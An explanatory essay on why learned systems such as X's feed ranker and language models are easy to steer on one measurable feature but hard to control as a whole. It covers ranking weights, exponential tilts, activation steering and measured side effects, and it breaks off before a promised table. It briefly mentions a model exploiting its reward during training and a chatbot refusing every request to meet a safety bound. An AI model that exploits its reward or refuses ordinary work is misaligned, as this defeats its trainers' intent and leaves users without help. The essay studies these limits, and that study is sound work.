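# Steering a learned system on narrow targets versus controlling its aggregate behavior

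## What it means to steer a target and to control the whole

A learned system is a computer system whose behavior comes from parameters fitted to data, not from rules written by a programmer. Examples include the model that orders posts in a social media feed and the language model behind a chatbot. The companies that run these systems adjust them constantly and can usually increase or decrease one measurable thing, such as replies to posts or formality in answers, but they can rarely promise how the system will behave as a whole.

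### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system picks a few items for a user out of a great many. Social media platforms mostly do this by predicting engagement, meaning the user's immediate reaction to a post, such as liking it, replying or continuing to watch. Arvind Narayanan explains why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A platform may care about revenue or even civic life, but nobody can trace either to the choice of a single post for a single user. But platforms can measure engagement for every post they show.

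The predictions come from a scoring function, s(u, i, c), which estimates how much user u will engage with item i in context c. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes an older design that still gives the right intuition. Each user and each item gets a list of the same length, perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and the score is the inner product of the user's list and the item's list. The system learns these numbers from past behavior. One of them may track something like comedy versus drama, though no engineer assigned it that meaning.

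X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow the remaining steps. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a post through the 2025 version. The system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts and drops those that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. A model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each remaining post. The code multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products, and applies further multipliers to get the ranking score, which determines what the user sees first. The default multipliers, for example, reduce the sum for a reply from an account the user does not follow to 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its original value.

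An operator who wants fewer reply-provoking posts at the top of the feed can lower the weight on replies, without retraining anything. Under weights published with the 2023 release, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, while post B has a 30% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. Counting only those two actions, A scores 0.10 + 0.54 = 0.64 and B scores 0.30 + 0.135 = 0.435, so A ranks first. Cutting the reply weight from 27 to 5 lowers A's score to 0.20 and B's to 0.325, so B ranks first. X's current settings can't be read from the 2025 code, because all 30 such weights in it default to zero and the company keeps the live values elsewhere.

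Rankers and language models are also becoming more similar technically. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the ranker X released in January 2026 uses a transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, and that X's engineers ported this transformer from the Grok-1 language model.

### How a language model writes, and what reward training does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the text and adds a correction to the vectors. The numbers at each stage are the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it to the text and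 runs the stack again. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe this process as nested loops. Generating one token takes a full pass through the layers, a reply takes many tokens, and a conversation takes many replies, with the user's answers added as new input.

The parameters, which number roughly between a billion and a trillion in modern models, stay fixed while the model runs. An operator can still change the activations, usually by adding a fixed vector at some layer. Researchers call this activation steering.

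Other interventions change the parameters. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then on a smaller set of example answers. Reward training usually comes last. The model writes its own answers, some procedure gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from a reward model, a second learned system fitted to people's choices between answers. Developers commonly subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes

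average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the penalty per nat. The penalty keeps the new model close to a trusted one but, as Amo Alonso and Pavone point out, it does not fix a reward that is out of date or that the model can exploit.

### Two meanings of "aggregate behavior"

A narrow target is a single measurable feature of the output that an operator wants more or less of, such as reply counts, formality or reward-model scores. "The whole" is harder to define because writers use it to mean two different things.

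Whole-model behavior is everything a model does over all the inputs it may receive. For a chatbot, that includes its answers to questions nobody has asked yet. This behavior is a property of the model alone, and in principle one could write it down as a huge table of inputs and outputs.

The population outcome is the state that a system and its users reach together over time: what people end up reading, what creators learn to post, and how attention spreads across accounts. This state is not in the model itself. De Pasquale and colleagues represent it with linked equations. The user's next state depends on their current state and on what the system recommended, x(t+1) = f(x(t), y(t)), and similar equations hold for the recommender and the creators. The recommender updates its predictions using data on what users do, so the system forms a closed loop, in which its outputs change its later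 inputs.

Even perfect knowledge of the ranking formula would not be enough to predict the outcome across the population. In 2023 Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains that the resulting gain in audience could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet, because score affects reach through a feedback loop with users.

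In Narayanan's simulation of demotion, a post spreads through a network by resharing, and the platform lowers the chance that each user sees it. A 10% cut in that chance hardly changes the post's reach, whereas a 20% cut shrinks it tenfold. The model is deliberately simple and its exact numbers don't matter, but it shows that a small adjustment can have almost no effect or a very large one.

Facebook is a real case, though the evidence is less clear. In 2018 its formula for "meaningful social interactions" weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. The company meant to favor friends and family, but later found that divisive content was gaining reach. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments high. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that this correction may have backfired too, since divisive posts attract comments, but says outsiders can't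 tell without more internal documents. Ordinary A/B tests, which give a change to a random group of users and compare them with the rest, would not settle the question either, because they assume that each user's behavior is independent of the others' and because harm to a society reaches both groups.

None of this shows that feeds do harm. In their 2019 essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon listed social harms from recommenders and argued that work on making recommenders serve their users would also help make advanced AI safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the evidence for the harms was weak, and Vendrov agreed and corrected the essay. Shah also argued that unless someone can name the specific problem a change is meant to fix, nobody can be confident even about whether its overall effect will be good or bad. An operator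 may know whether a change will raise or lower the reply count without knowing whether it will leave users better or worse off.

### The logic of the two claims

Write u for a setting the operator can choose, such as a ranking weight, a steering vector or a round of training. A steering claim then has this form:

*There is a setting u that raises (or lowers) feature f, on average, over the inputs tried.*

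A guarantee reads differently:

*Under setting u, for every input, every behavior that matters and every later time, the required property holds.*

Weaker guarantees allow failures up to a stated rate or cover only a stated range of inputs, but they still apply to cases that nobody has examined.

The difference has nothing to do with neural networks. Take a lookup table with a million rows, each pairing an input with an answer. An operator edits some rows, tries 1,000 inputs, and finds that the average answer has moved in the right direction. The steering claim is now established. The other 999,000 rows could contain anything, and one bad answer among them refutes the guarantee while leaving the steering claim untouched. If a property holds for all inputs then it holds for the ones tried, and the inference does not run backwards. (A random sample would support a statistical statement about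 the unseen rows, at a price that climbs as failures get rarer.)

The more behaviors a system has, the less likely an intervention is to leave all the others intact. Suppose an intervention leaves each of 1,000 other behaviors intact with probability 99.9% and, generously, that they break independently. The chance that all of them survive is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

A narrow target supplies its own measure of success, but to control the whole, someone also has to say what property it should have. A guarantee about "every behavior that matters" has no definite content until someone lists those behaviors. An engineer on Netflix's recommender, commenting on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, wrote of having no idea what it would mean for such a system to be "aligned" with its users, or how to measure progress toward that. One can accept this difficulty without agreeing with the engineer's further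 suggestion that Netflix is already doing well enough.

A stronger claim can still be achievable, though. X's 48-hour rule guarantees that no older post reaches the main ranking model. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the limit is written into the code, outside the learned part of the system, so it holds whatever the model has learned. The guarantee covers only the ranking pipeline, however, and the feed also includes a video carousel that draws on a separate product whose code X has not released.

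Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, has more precise terms for some of this, and *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies them to generative models. An output is *reachable* from an opening prompt if some sequence of user inputs produces it. A system is *controllable* on a set of outputs if every output in the set is reachable from every opening. The paper's example has four openings: a bare start-of-text marker, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". The user asks for sentences of various lengths. Suppose lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the openings, and other lengths from fewer. No length is reachable from all four, so the strict controllable set is empty. If an output may be unreachable from up to a quarter of the openings, the set contains all four lengths. Amo Alonso and Pavone favor this kind of relaxation for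 real models, because a single hostile context is enough to empty the strict set.

Controllability in this sense is weaker than a guarantee about behavior, which requires one setting that works for every opening. Controllability requires only that some input exist for each opening, and that input may differ each time. Even when a suitable input exists, there may be no known way to find it.

### Average, set value, worst case

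"We can control this feature" may mean that an operator can shift the feature's average, get a particular value on request, or ensure that the feature never passes some limit. People confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Shifting an average is the least demanding goal. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. The platforms' predictions of engagement are therefore poor guides to any one person, but over millions of people they are accurate enough to support a business.

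Setting a feature to a requested value is harder than shifting it. Cheng and colleagues asked language models for stories at a chosen level of formality, from 0 to 1, and had a separate model score the results. In the Qwen family, bigger models followed the requests more closely, so the requests did affect the output. But without worked examples in the prompt, even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for picking formality at random and the experiment's tolerance of 0.1. Better prompting helped a good deal. Given five examples and five turns of dialogue with feedback, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model covered the full range with a median error of 0.09, while a similar-sized model, SmolLM3-3B, failed to cover it with the same help. Precise control of a single feature is therefore possible in some cases, but success with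 one model is little reason to expect it from another.

Limiting the worst case is also different from improving the average. If an intervention cuts toxic replies from 100 in 10,000 to 20, the average has improved, but we can't infer how bad the remaining 20 are or what a determined user could provoke. Vendrov and Nixon define robustness as never failing catastrophically "even on unseen or adversarially selected inputs", which no average can establish. Meeting a worst-case limit isn't the same as having control either, because a chatbot that refuses every request satisfies any bound on toxicity.

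Amo Alonso and Pavone make a related distinction between a benchmark, which measures typical behavior on a fixed test set, and a certificate, which includes a proof and a statement of when it can fail. They add that a certificate holds regardless of the distribution of prompts. That seems too strong for certificates obtained by sampling. Cheng and colleagues, whose method is one of Amo Alonso and Pavone's main examples, say that its guarantees hold for the inputs, starting prompts and measure that the tester chose, and do not transfer to new choices. For example, a certificate for formality in story writing is useful, but it does not cover legal advice.

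### A pattern with several proposed causes

Researchers working separately on feeds, activation steering and reward training have found that learned systems are easy to steer and hard to control, though no theorem shows that they must be. Logic alone cannot explain this pattern, because aircraft and power grids pose the same "for every case" problem and engineers still certify them, often by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them continuously, without fully understanding the machine.

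Four causes may explain why learned systems have proved harder to control. Different behaviors share representations inside a model, so changing one can change others. Training generalizes, so what a model learns from one kind of input can affect its behavior on inputs the trainers never considered. Users and creators respond to what a system shows them, and their responses become its next inputs. Finally, checking a claim about aggregate behavior takes far more work than checking a claim about one measured feature. Shared representations and generalization mainly affect whole-model behavior, while feedback mainly affects the population outcome. Anyone who wants a guarantee about either must do the extra checking.

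## Why a single target is easy to move

The last steps of a recommender are ordinary arithmetic, so they show most clearly how an operator moves a single target. X's 2025 code left its weights at zero, but on August 13, 2026 the company published working values. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a news report from the Russian site SecurityLab, lists many of them. Outsiders can't confirm that X's servers run exactly this code, and X has since changed some of the numbers, but the published values are good enough to work through real cases.

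### Adding to a score

The ranking score is still a weighted sum of predicted reactions, though X's model now predicts dozens of them. In August a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the chance that one particular viewer will react, not a count of past reactions. Some readers mistakenly divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a correction the next day. On average, the chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.023.

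The operator's simplest option is to add a bonus to this sum. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced "a small tweak" in favor of mutuals (people who follow each other). Bier explained that the ranker had lacked data on mutuals, so friends appeared less often in users' replies and the reply section felt like a battleground among strangers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the August code, the tweak adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 on original posts when the viewer and author follow each other.

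Suppose a friend's post has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. Counting only those two reactions, the bonus raises its score from 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 to 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. If the chance of a reply is only 0.1%, the score rises from 0.055 to 0.07. So the bonus mostly helps friends' posts that already have a higher predicted chance of a reply. X can easily count replies between mutuals, but it is much less clear how to measure whether a reply section feels less like a battleground.

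What a higher score achieves depends on the competition. X's code gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. If the cutoff for a given viewer is a score of 0.30, a post at 0.20 gains nothing from a bonus of 0.05 and gets in with a bonus of 0.11. The cutoff differs from one viewer to the next, so over a large audience the chance of appearing rises more smoothly. A common model of this is the softmax, which turns scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities:

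P(the feed shows item i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The odds of item i are its own term divided by the sum of all the other terms. Adding a bonus b to its score turns e^(sᵢ) into e^b × e^(sᵢ) and leaves the other terms alone, so the bonus multiplies the item's odds by e^b. A bonus of 0.7 roughly doubles them. An item with a 1% chance of appearing then has a chance of just under 2%, and an item at 50% moves to about 67%. All the other items lose the same fraction of their probability, so their odds relative to one another don't change. (In practice the scores need a scale. If the model divides every score by a number T, the factor becomes e^(b/T), and as T shrinks toward zero the softmax turns into plain sorting.)

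This calculation assumes that a bonus for one post doesn't change the scores of the others. X's main model meets that condition because its design prevents candidate posts from influencing one another's predictions. Some later steps do compare posts, including one that spreads similar posts apart, so a bonus can still slightly affect neighboring posts.

### Multiplying a score down

The operator usually demotes a post by multiplying its score by a number below 1. X, for example, applies a 0.75 multiplier to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the multiplier also applies to replies and reposts from followed accounts. Another set of multipliers keeps one author from filling the feed. An author's first post keeps its whole score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%.

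A multiplier lowers a high score more than a low one. Under the softmax, multiplying a score of 4 by 0.75 removes 1 point and cuts the post's odds to 37% of what they were. A post with a score of 1 loses only 0.25 points and keeps 78% of its odds. Multiplying a negative score would move the post up instead of down, since 0.75 × (−2) is −1.5. X's code avoids this by first mapping all negative totals to a narrow range just above zero.

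YouTube changed its recommendations and measured the outcome. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the content on the site. The videos stayed up, and viewers could still find them through search or have them recommended if they subscribed to the channel.

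YouTube first needed a workable definition of the target. *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, which the company published that December, describes the method. Outside evaluators rated videos using public guidelines, with up to nine opinions per video and certified experts for subjects such as medicine. YouTube then trained models on the evaluators' consensus and ran them over hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. After more than 30 changes, the time US viewers spent watching this content through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average. That figure compares the average for the 28 days from September 17 to October 14 with the level when YouTube began acting in January.

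This is good evidence that a platform can push one category down a long way in nine months. But it is YouTube's own before-and-after figure, with no comparison group, and it covers only one route to the videos in one country. It doesn't show what people watched instead, or how many reached the same videos through search or links from other sites. If YouTube measured the drop with the same classifiers that chose which videos to demote, then both the starting and final levels omit any borderline videos the classifiers missed.

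### Ordering a number of views

Bonuses and multipliers change the odds that a post is shown, but the number of favored posts in the feed still depends on competition with other posts. An operator can also set that number directly. For new authors, X takes an approach halfway between the two. In the August settings, the code could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around 15th or 16th place in a viewer's feed, even if its predicted engagement would have left it much lower.

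TikTok's "heating" is the clearest case of an outright quota. Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) described the practice from internal documents and six current and former employees. Staff choose a video and enter the number of views they want, and the system makes sure the video reaches it, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. The reports don't describe the code, but the software can simply keep placing the video in feeds until a counter reaches the number. It can do this without a model of why people watch or enjoy videos, because it directly controls how often each one is shown.

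Promoting selected videos is an official part of TikTok. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the US appeals court that ruled on TikTok's challenge to a forced sale, listed three things that determine what a user sees: the recommendation engine, content moderation, and decisions to promote or filter videos. TikTok told the court that a person reviews every video before the company promotes it, and that a separate US subsidiary approves promotion and demotion in the United States.

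According to the MINT Heating Playbook, an internal TikTok document quoted by Forbes, heated videos accounted for around 1–2% of total daily video views. A TikTok spokesperson told Forbes that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds, the app's main feeds. These figures may be compatible, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of videos. If both describe the same material, one video in 50,000 would receive 1–2% of all views, so a heated video would get, on average, 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. That is plausible, since the purpose of heating is to deliver views and most videos on any platform get few.

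However, the figures may not cover the same material. The spokesperson was describing promotion in the United States, while the playbook passage Forbes quoted doesn't specify a country. The phrase "videos in For You feeds" is also ambiguous. If it meant every appearance of a video in a feed, the 0.002% would roughly measure views, and the two figures really would conflict.

Heating reliably produces views, whatever the purpose. TikTok's documents list aims such as attracting influencers, promoting diverse content and rescuing good videos that the algorithm missed. Employees used heating, against company policy, to promote their own accounts and those of people close to them, and one such incident brought an account more than three million views. The playbook also claims that a little heating has a "leverage effect", producing more mid-sized creators and a more varied pool of videos. Forbes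 reported no measurement of this effect on the overall population, and reaching a view target for individual videos is not evidence of it.

### The smallest change that moves a feature

How much of a system's other behavior has to change when one feature changes? The question has an exact answer. Let p(x) be the probability that a system produces output x, and let f(x) be 1 if the output has some feature and 0 if it doesn't. The operator wants the feature to appear in a share μ of outputs. Many different distributions q would satisfy this, and the least disruptive is the one with the smallest KL divergence from p:

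KL(q ‖ p) = the sum over all x of q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)).

Two conditions apply: the probabilities must add up to 1, and the average of f must equal μ. Calculus gives the solution through Lagrange multipliers. Raising q(x) slightly changes the divergence at the rate ln(q(x)/p(x)) + 1. At the minimum this rate must equal λf(x) plus a constant, for some number λ. If it didn't, the operator could shift a little probability between outputs, keep both conditions, and end up with a smaller divergence. Solving for q gives

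p′(x) = p(x) e^(λf(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the operator chooses λ to hit the target. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. It favors outputs with the feature by a constant factor and makes no other distinction between outputs. A softmax ranker already behaves this way: giving every item with the feature the same bonus b produces exactly this tilt, with λ = b.

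The solution is also unique. Every distribution q that hits the same target satisfies

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p).

The proof follows from ln(p′(x)/p(x)) = λf(x) − ln Z, which depends on the output x only through f. Since q and p′ have the same average of f, this quantity also has the same average under both. The second term on the right is the least change needed to hit the target, and the first is any change beyond that.

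Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied this theorem to language models, allowing several features at once. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) gives the example of a model that writes biographies only of scientists, half of them women. Finding λ is the easy part. Khalifa and colleagues take a batch of outputs from the original model, weight each one by e^(λf(x)), and adjust λ until the weighted average of f(x) reaches the target.

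Now suppose a feature appears in 1% of outputs and the operator wants 2%. Each output with the feature becomes exactly twice as likely, and each of the others keeps 0.98/0.99, or about 99%, of its probability. The required λ is about 0.70. The divergence is

0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0139 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.004 nats.

We can read that number as evidence per output. An observer would need about 770 outputs, on average, to tell the new system from the old one at odds of 20 to 1.

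The effect on everything else is just as small. No event can more than double in probability, because no single output does. If the original model gave a dangerous answer once in a million replies, the new one gives it at most twice in a million. No event's probability changes by more than one percentage point, since only one percentage point of probability has moved. A cut like YouTube's also requires only a small change. If a category made up 1% of recommended viewing and fell by 70% to 0.3%, the smallest possible change would be about 0.003 nats. Turning a 1% feature into one that every output has would require a change of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is over a thousand times as large as the change needed to double it.

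The protection depends on the shape of the tilt, not just on the small divergence. A different change, also with a KL divergence of about 0.004 nats, could raise an event's probability from one in a million to seven in ten thousand. A small KL divergence from the old model is therefore not enough to rule out such an increase.

Some spillover, meaning change in behavior that the operator didn't aim at, remains even in the ideal case. Suppose the feature is sarcasm, and 30% of sarcastic replies are rude compared with 1% of the others. Doubling sarcasm from 1% to 2% of replies raises the overall rate of rudeness from 1.29% to 1.58%. The tilt doesn't change how often either kind of reply is rude, so the whole increase comes from the additional sarcastic replies. Repeated pushes also compound, so ten pushes, each limited to a factor of two, together allow a factor of 1,024.

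An operator with a perfect detector for the feature could carry out the ideal push exactly. The software keeps every reply that has the feature. It keeps a reply without the feature with a probability of about 49.5%, and otherwise asks the model for another. Half of all replies survive, so each one takes two attempts on average. Applying the same rule to every prompt also ensures that no event becomes more than about 2.02 times as likely on any prompt, including prompts nobody has tried. Larger pushes take many more attempts, and going from 1% to 50% would take an average of 50 per reply.

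So an ideal intervention on one target would barely change the system's overall behavior. If operators still see other behaviors shift, the cause must be how real tools work or what happens after the intervention.

Most real tools don't sort finished outputs by whether they have the feature. Khalifa and colleagues could write down the ideal distribution but not sample from it directly, so they trained a second model to imitate it and measured how far the imitation was from the ideal. Any gap is a change beyond what the formula specifies. A steering vector acts while the model is still generating text, and nothing in the method makes its effect follow the formula. The target of RLHF with a KL penalty is a tilt of this kind, with the reward in place of f and λ = 1/β, but training only approximates it.

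The mathematics describes a single change to fixed probabilities, but on a platform, creators adapt after the change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of X's code releases, Mick reports that X has built labels that remove reply points from posts that fish for replies, though Mick couldn't confirm from the public code that the penalty was live.

### Fast feedback on the right number

Because X's model makes its predictions before the code applies the weights, an engineer can also recompute old rankings with a new weight and immediately see which posts would have moved. X has made this possible for outsiders too. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch interview in which Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, says that people can run the ranker themselves.

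A live test also gives results quickly. An operator needs about 2,300 outputs from each version to detect a rise from 1% to 2% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real effect). A large platform serves that many posts in far less than a minute, and the operator already knows which rate to measure.

If the push fails, anyone on the team can see it in that same number, as when a heated video's view count stalls below its quota. The operator can then strengthen or weaken the push and check again. X's recent changes look like this kind of tuning. In Mick's record, the weight on "not interested", a button for rejecting a post, went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, growing in magnitude by exactly 10% each time. Smaller increases followed in early November and early December, bringing it to −55.72.

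Even a change to a single weight needs careful interpretation, because a ranking depends only on how the weights compare with one another. X also raised the weight on a like, from 0.5 in August to 0.708 by December. As a result, the penalty for "not interested" fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79, even though it rose from 2.2 to 2.8 when measured in copied links, which had a weight of 20 at both dates.

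## Activation steering and the behaviors it moves by accident

Activation steering, unlike X's ranking weights, acts on numbers the model is still using to work out its next word. Many behaviors depend on those numbers, so changing them to move one behavior usually moves others too.

### Adding, removing and gating a direction

Suppose an operator wants a language model to write more formally. The operator collects formal and informal examples, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Averaging each group gives two vectors, μ₊ for the formal examples and μ₋ for the informal ones. The steering vector is their difference, v = μ₊ − μ₋. While the model runs, the software replaces the activation h at that layer with

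h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α makes the writing less formal. Building a vector takes little data. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) used 256 examples for training and another 100 to choose settings such as α.

Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. Let u be v rescaled to length 1. The inner product h·u measures how much of that direction h contains, and ablation replaces h with h − (h·u)u, which sets this amount to zero. A variant sets it to the average for the negative examples. Addition shifts every activation by the same vector, whereas ablation changes each activation by an amount that depends on how much of the direction it contained.

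Conditional steering adds a check to either method. The software compares the prompt's activation with a second vector and intervenes only if the two are similar enough. This is meant to leave the model's responses to unrelated prompts unchanged.

In May 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave the best-known demonstration of steering. It had used a technique called dictionary learning to find millions of "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, each a direction in the activations that responds to a recognizable concept. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic turned that feature up and put the modified model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the model mentioned the bridge in its replies to most queries. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it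 wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

Anthropic called this "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change was precise in that it altered a single feature, but its effect on behavior was broad. However, Anthropic had deliberately steered the feature strongly to make the effect obvious.

### Why other behaviors move

A simple linear model explains much of the spillover. Suppose a later part of the network gauges some other behavior, such as hedging, by taking the inner product of the activation with a vector w. Before steering, the hedging score is w·h. After steering it is

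w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v),

so the score shifts by α(w·v). The shift is zero only if w is perpendicular to v. Ablation has the same weakness, because it changes the score by −(h·u)(w·u).

In a two-dimensional model with h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the hedging score w · h starts at 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Two interventions that aren't aimed at hedging still change this score. Adding 2v moves h to (5, 4) and raises the score to 6.2. Ablating v moves h to (0, 4) and lowers the score to 3.2.

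The way operators build v makes such overlaps likely. Since v = μ₊ − μ₋, w·v is the average hedging score of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. If the formal examples also hedge more, w·v is positive, and adding v makes the model hedge more. The same goes for any other property that differs between the two groups, including ones the operator never noticed.

Even unrelated directions overlap slightly. In a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models of about 8 billion parameters, if v and w have length 1, then w·v is the cosine of the angle between them. If the axes are chosen so that v lies along the first one, w·v is the first coordinate of w. The squares of w's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so if w points in a random direction, each square averages 1/4,096. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016.

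A single unrelated behavior thus moves by only about 1.6% as much as the target, but the shifts add up across many behaviors. For 1,000 of them, the squared shifts sum to about 1,000/4,096 = 0.24 of the target's squared shift. The square root of that is 0.49, so the root-sum-square shift of the unrelated behaviors is about half the target's shift. The largest single shift among them would be about 5% of the target's.

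A model with many more features than dimensions can't do much better than this random arrangement. Suppose it uses N directions in d dimensions, and make a table of the cosines between every pair of them. As a matrix, the table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and these add up to N, so their squares add up to at least N²/d. That total also equals the sum of all the squared cosines, N of which are the 1s for each direction paired with itself. The average squared cosine between different directions must therefore be at least

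(N − d) / (d(N − 1)),

which is very close to 1/d when N is much larger than d. With a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap can't fall noticeably below 0.016.

Real directions overlap more than random ones because models learn them from text in which concepts occur together. If the directions that matter lie mostly within 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine rises to 1/√100 = 0.1. The combined movement of the same 1,000 behaviors is then more than three times that of the target.

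### Where the linear picture fails

The same shift in a score can change behavior by different amounts. If the score acts like log-odds, a shift of 0.5 raises a behavior's rate from 50% to 62%, but from 1% to only 1.6%. Small changes can also have no effect, since many of a network's units respond only when their input passes a threshold. Some of the thousand tiny shifts may therefore never reach the output, so the calculation may overstate the problem.

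Steering damages the original content of an activation, negligibly at low doses but much more as the dose rises. Transformers rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else. Suppose the added vector αv is perpendicular to the original activation h. If αv is a tenth as long as h, rescaling shrinks the original content by about 0.5%. If they are the same length, it shrinks by 29%, and if αv is three times as long, by 68%.

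In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, using "steering factors" from −20 to 20. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range for all 29 features. Rescaling may be part of the reason, although the researchers didn't test this.

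Steering also changed behaviors it didn't target, even inside the safe range. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's score on a test of gender bias by 10% and on age bias by 13%. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration raised it by only 3.9%.

Some of that may come from associations in the training text. If writers who oppose abortion also tend to oppose immigration, even the ideal push described in the previous section would shift both, just as pushing the model toward sarcasm also made it ruder. This is consistent with preliminary tests by Anthropic, in which changing the model's political answers through prompts had side effects similar to those of steering. But association can't explain why the immigration feature had so little effect. Anthropic's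 explanation is that dictionary learning identifies features by the texts that activate them, and a feature that responds to a topic need not control what the model says about it.

The linear picture also assumes that each behavior has one fixed direction. Some behaviors may have several directions, or different ones for different prompts. A steered model's output also becomes part of its input, so changing one word can alter everything that follows.

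### Measuring the side effects

Researchers can measure spillover without settling these questions. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Their main interventions against unwanted content targeted two kinds of hallucination (answers that conflict with a supplied text, and unsupported factual claims) and two kinds of bias (stereotyped answers, and agreement with toxic statements about groups of people). After each intervention, they tested the model on the target and on everything else in a collection of 18 datasets.

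The comparison covered five methods. Three of them, DIM, ACE and CAA, use the direction given by the difference between mean activations. DIM removes that direction, ACE resets it to a baseline, and CAA adds it. The other two, PCA and LAT, add the direction along which activations, or differences between them, vary most. Each method was tested at layers in the middle of the model and, if it has an adjustable strength, at strengths from −3 to 3. The comparison used each method's best settings on a validation set.

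If y is a test score before steering and y′ the score after it, both between 0 and 1, the two measures are

effectiveness = the average, over the target's datasets, of (y′ − y)/(1 − y),

entanglement = the square root of the average, over all other datasets, of (y′ − y)².

A rise from 80% to 85% on the target counts as 0.25, because it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. If three other tests move by +3, −4 and 0 points, entanglement is √((9 + 16 + 0)/3), or about 2.9 points, even though the average change is −0.3. Squaring the changes keeps gains on one test from canceling out losses on another, but it also makes random noise count as entanglement, since every fluctuation becomes positive.

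DIM and ACE worked best against bias. No method worked reliably against hallucination, and ACE made it worse in Gemma. The search for settings may have contributed to the problem. To reduce unsupported claims with CAA, it chose a dose of +2 for Llama and Qwen but −3, the opposite direction, for Gemma. The chosen settings scored only 11 to 14% on 200 validation questions. Scores that low can vary by about 2 points depending on which questions are in the set, so some settings may have been chosen by chance.

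The table below gives average side effects in percentage points, with the share due to harmful changes in parentheses. "Honesty" combines common misconceptions with subtly altering a user's opinion when rephrasing it. "Social behavior" includes flattery and pretending to be human.

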